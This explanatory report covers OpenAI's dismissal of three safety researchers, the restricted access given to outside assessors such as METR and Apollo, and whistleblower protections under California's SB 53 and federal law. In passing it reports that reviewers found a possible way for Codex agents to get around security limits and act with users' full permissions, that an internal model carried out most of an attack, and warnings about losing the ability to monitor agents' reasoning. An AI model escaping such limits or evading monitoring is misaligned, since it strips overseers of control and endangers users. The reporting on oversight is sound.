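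Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

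Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises the letter's other denials. The three say that they were not the source of a press report about the new architectures, and that board members and senior executives knew of their outside contacts. Wang says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told an executive.

An outsider can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Disappearing messages could point to a leak or an ordinary habit of privacy. The researchers may also have broken a real rule while trying to do their jobs. OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the details from the public, since they may involve the secret itself, but that doesn't explain why it gave the three nothing in writing.

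Without an explanation, employees who deal with outside reviewers can't tell which conversation led to the three researchers losing their jobs, so their safest course is to say less. The researchers said they feared that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Fear of punishment may also have delayed the report of the missing drives at Los Alamos.

### Outside reviewers under escort

OpenAI had already tried to combine secrecy with outside scrutiny. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring agents. According to The Straits Times, the two worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. Under these rules, which are ordinary for visitors to a secure site, they still found serious flaws, including a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security limits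 and act with their users' full permissions.

Some rules for the separate Hugging Face inquiry were stricter. METR could ask for data but not collect it directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had closed off access to the research model behind most of the attack, and METR could not query it. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

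On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describe the terms for Apollo.

| | Hugging Face inquiry | Review of agent monitoring | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
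| Size | Three researchers, six days on site | Two researchers, three weeks | Six people, four months |
| Staff they could question | Spoke to nine researchers in some depth | Some technical staff | Pre-approved employees; others only after involving OpenAI |
| What OpenAI could remove from the public report | Anything not already public | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
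| What reviewers could say about removals | Whether anything important had gone unexplained | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement | How they affected its conclusions |

Apollo's terms are better than the earlier ones in some respects. But Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company delay or weaken a warning from its own staff.

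In September Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told the broadcaster NPR, in the report that Boise State Public Radio carried, that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where they could see what employees were worried about. OpenAI has a security reason for this, since the 2023 hacker took details of GPT-4 from Slack, but no real employee works without it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the reviewers as well as the staff they may question. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

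The limits on publication may matter more. Transluce can't publish its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, and an internal model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, says assessors can receive even source code and training data when an evaluation needs them.

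Anthropic has offered METR broader access, including office space and internal tools, but it tells employees not to share model architectures because it thinks those details are especially likely to leak. The concern is understandable, since METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But the restriction leaves METR without information it might need to judge whether a new design can be monitored.

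### Protection for staff who report a danger

Employees had complained about secrecy rules well before the October dismissals. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in a 2024 open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, overrides such agreements in some cases. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk of a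 single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That would force a company to produce the kind of evidence OpenAI has kept private. But SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may report, so it would probably not cover the researchers' conversations with METR, even if it covered their warnings to managers. The law also leaves out most ordinary engineers, including the one on call at the weekend who may be first to see an agent misbehave. They have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly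 protects reports of illegal conduct and so may not cover a report about an experiment that is dangerous but legal.

Employees in classified programmes can report safety concerns to even fewer people. A cleared employee who takes a secret to a journalist or an uncleared safety group may be committing a crime, however serious the danger. Under a 1998 law, intelligence staff and contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Later rules forbid agencies from revoking an employee's clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. Without that protection, an agency could easily end an employee's career without dismissing them.

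A complaint made this way can stall with the official who is supposed to send it to Congress. In 2019 the intelligence inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress within seven days, after government lawyers advised that he didn't have to. The 1998 law covers only intelligence activities and excludes differences of opinion on policy. A researcher at a weapons laboratory who thought a model unsafe would probably have to go to the Energy Department's inspector general instead, and might find nobody there with both the clearance to hear the details and the expertise to judge them.
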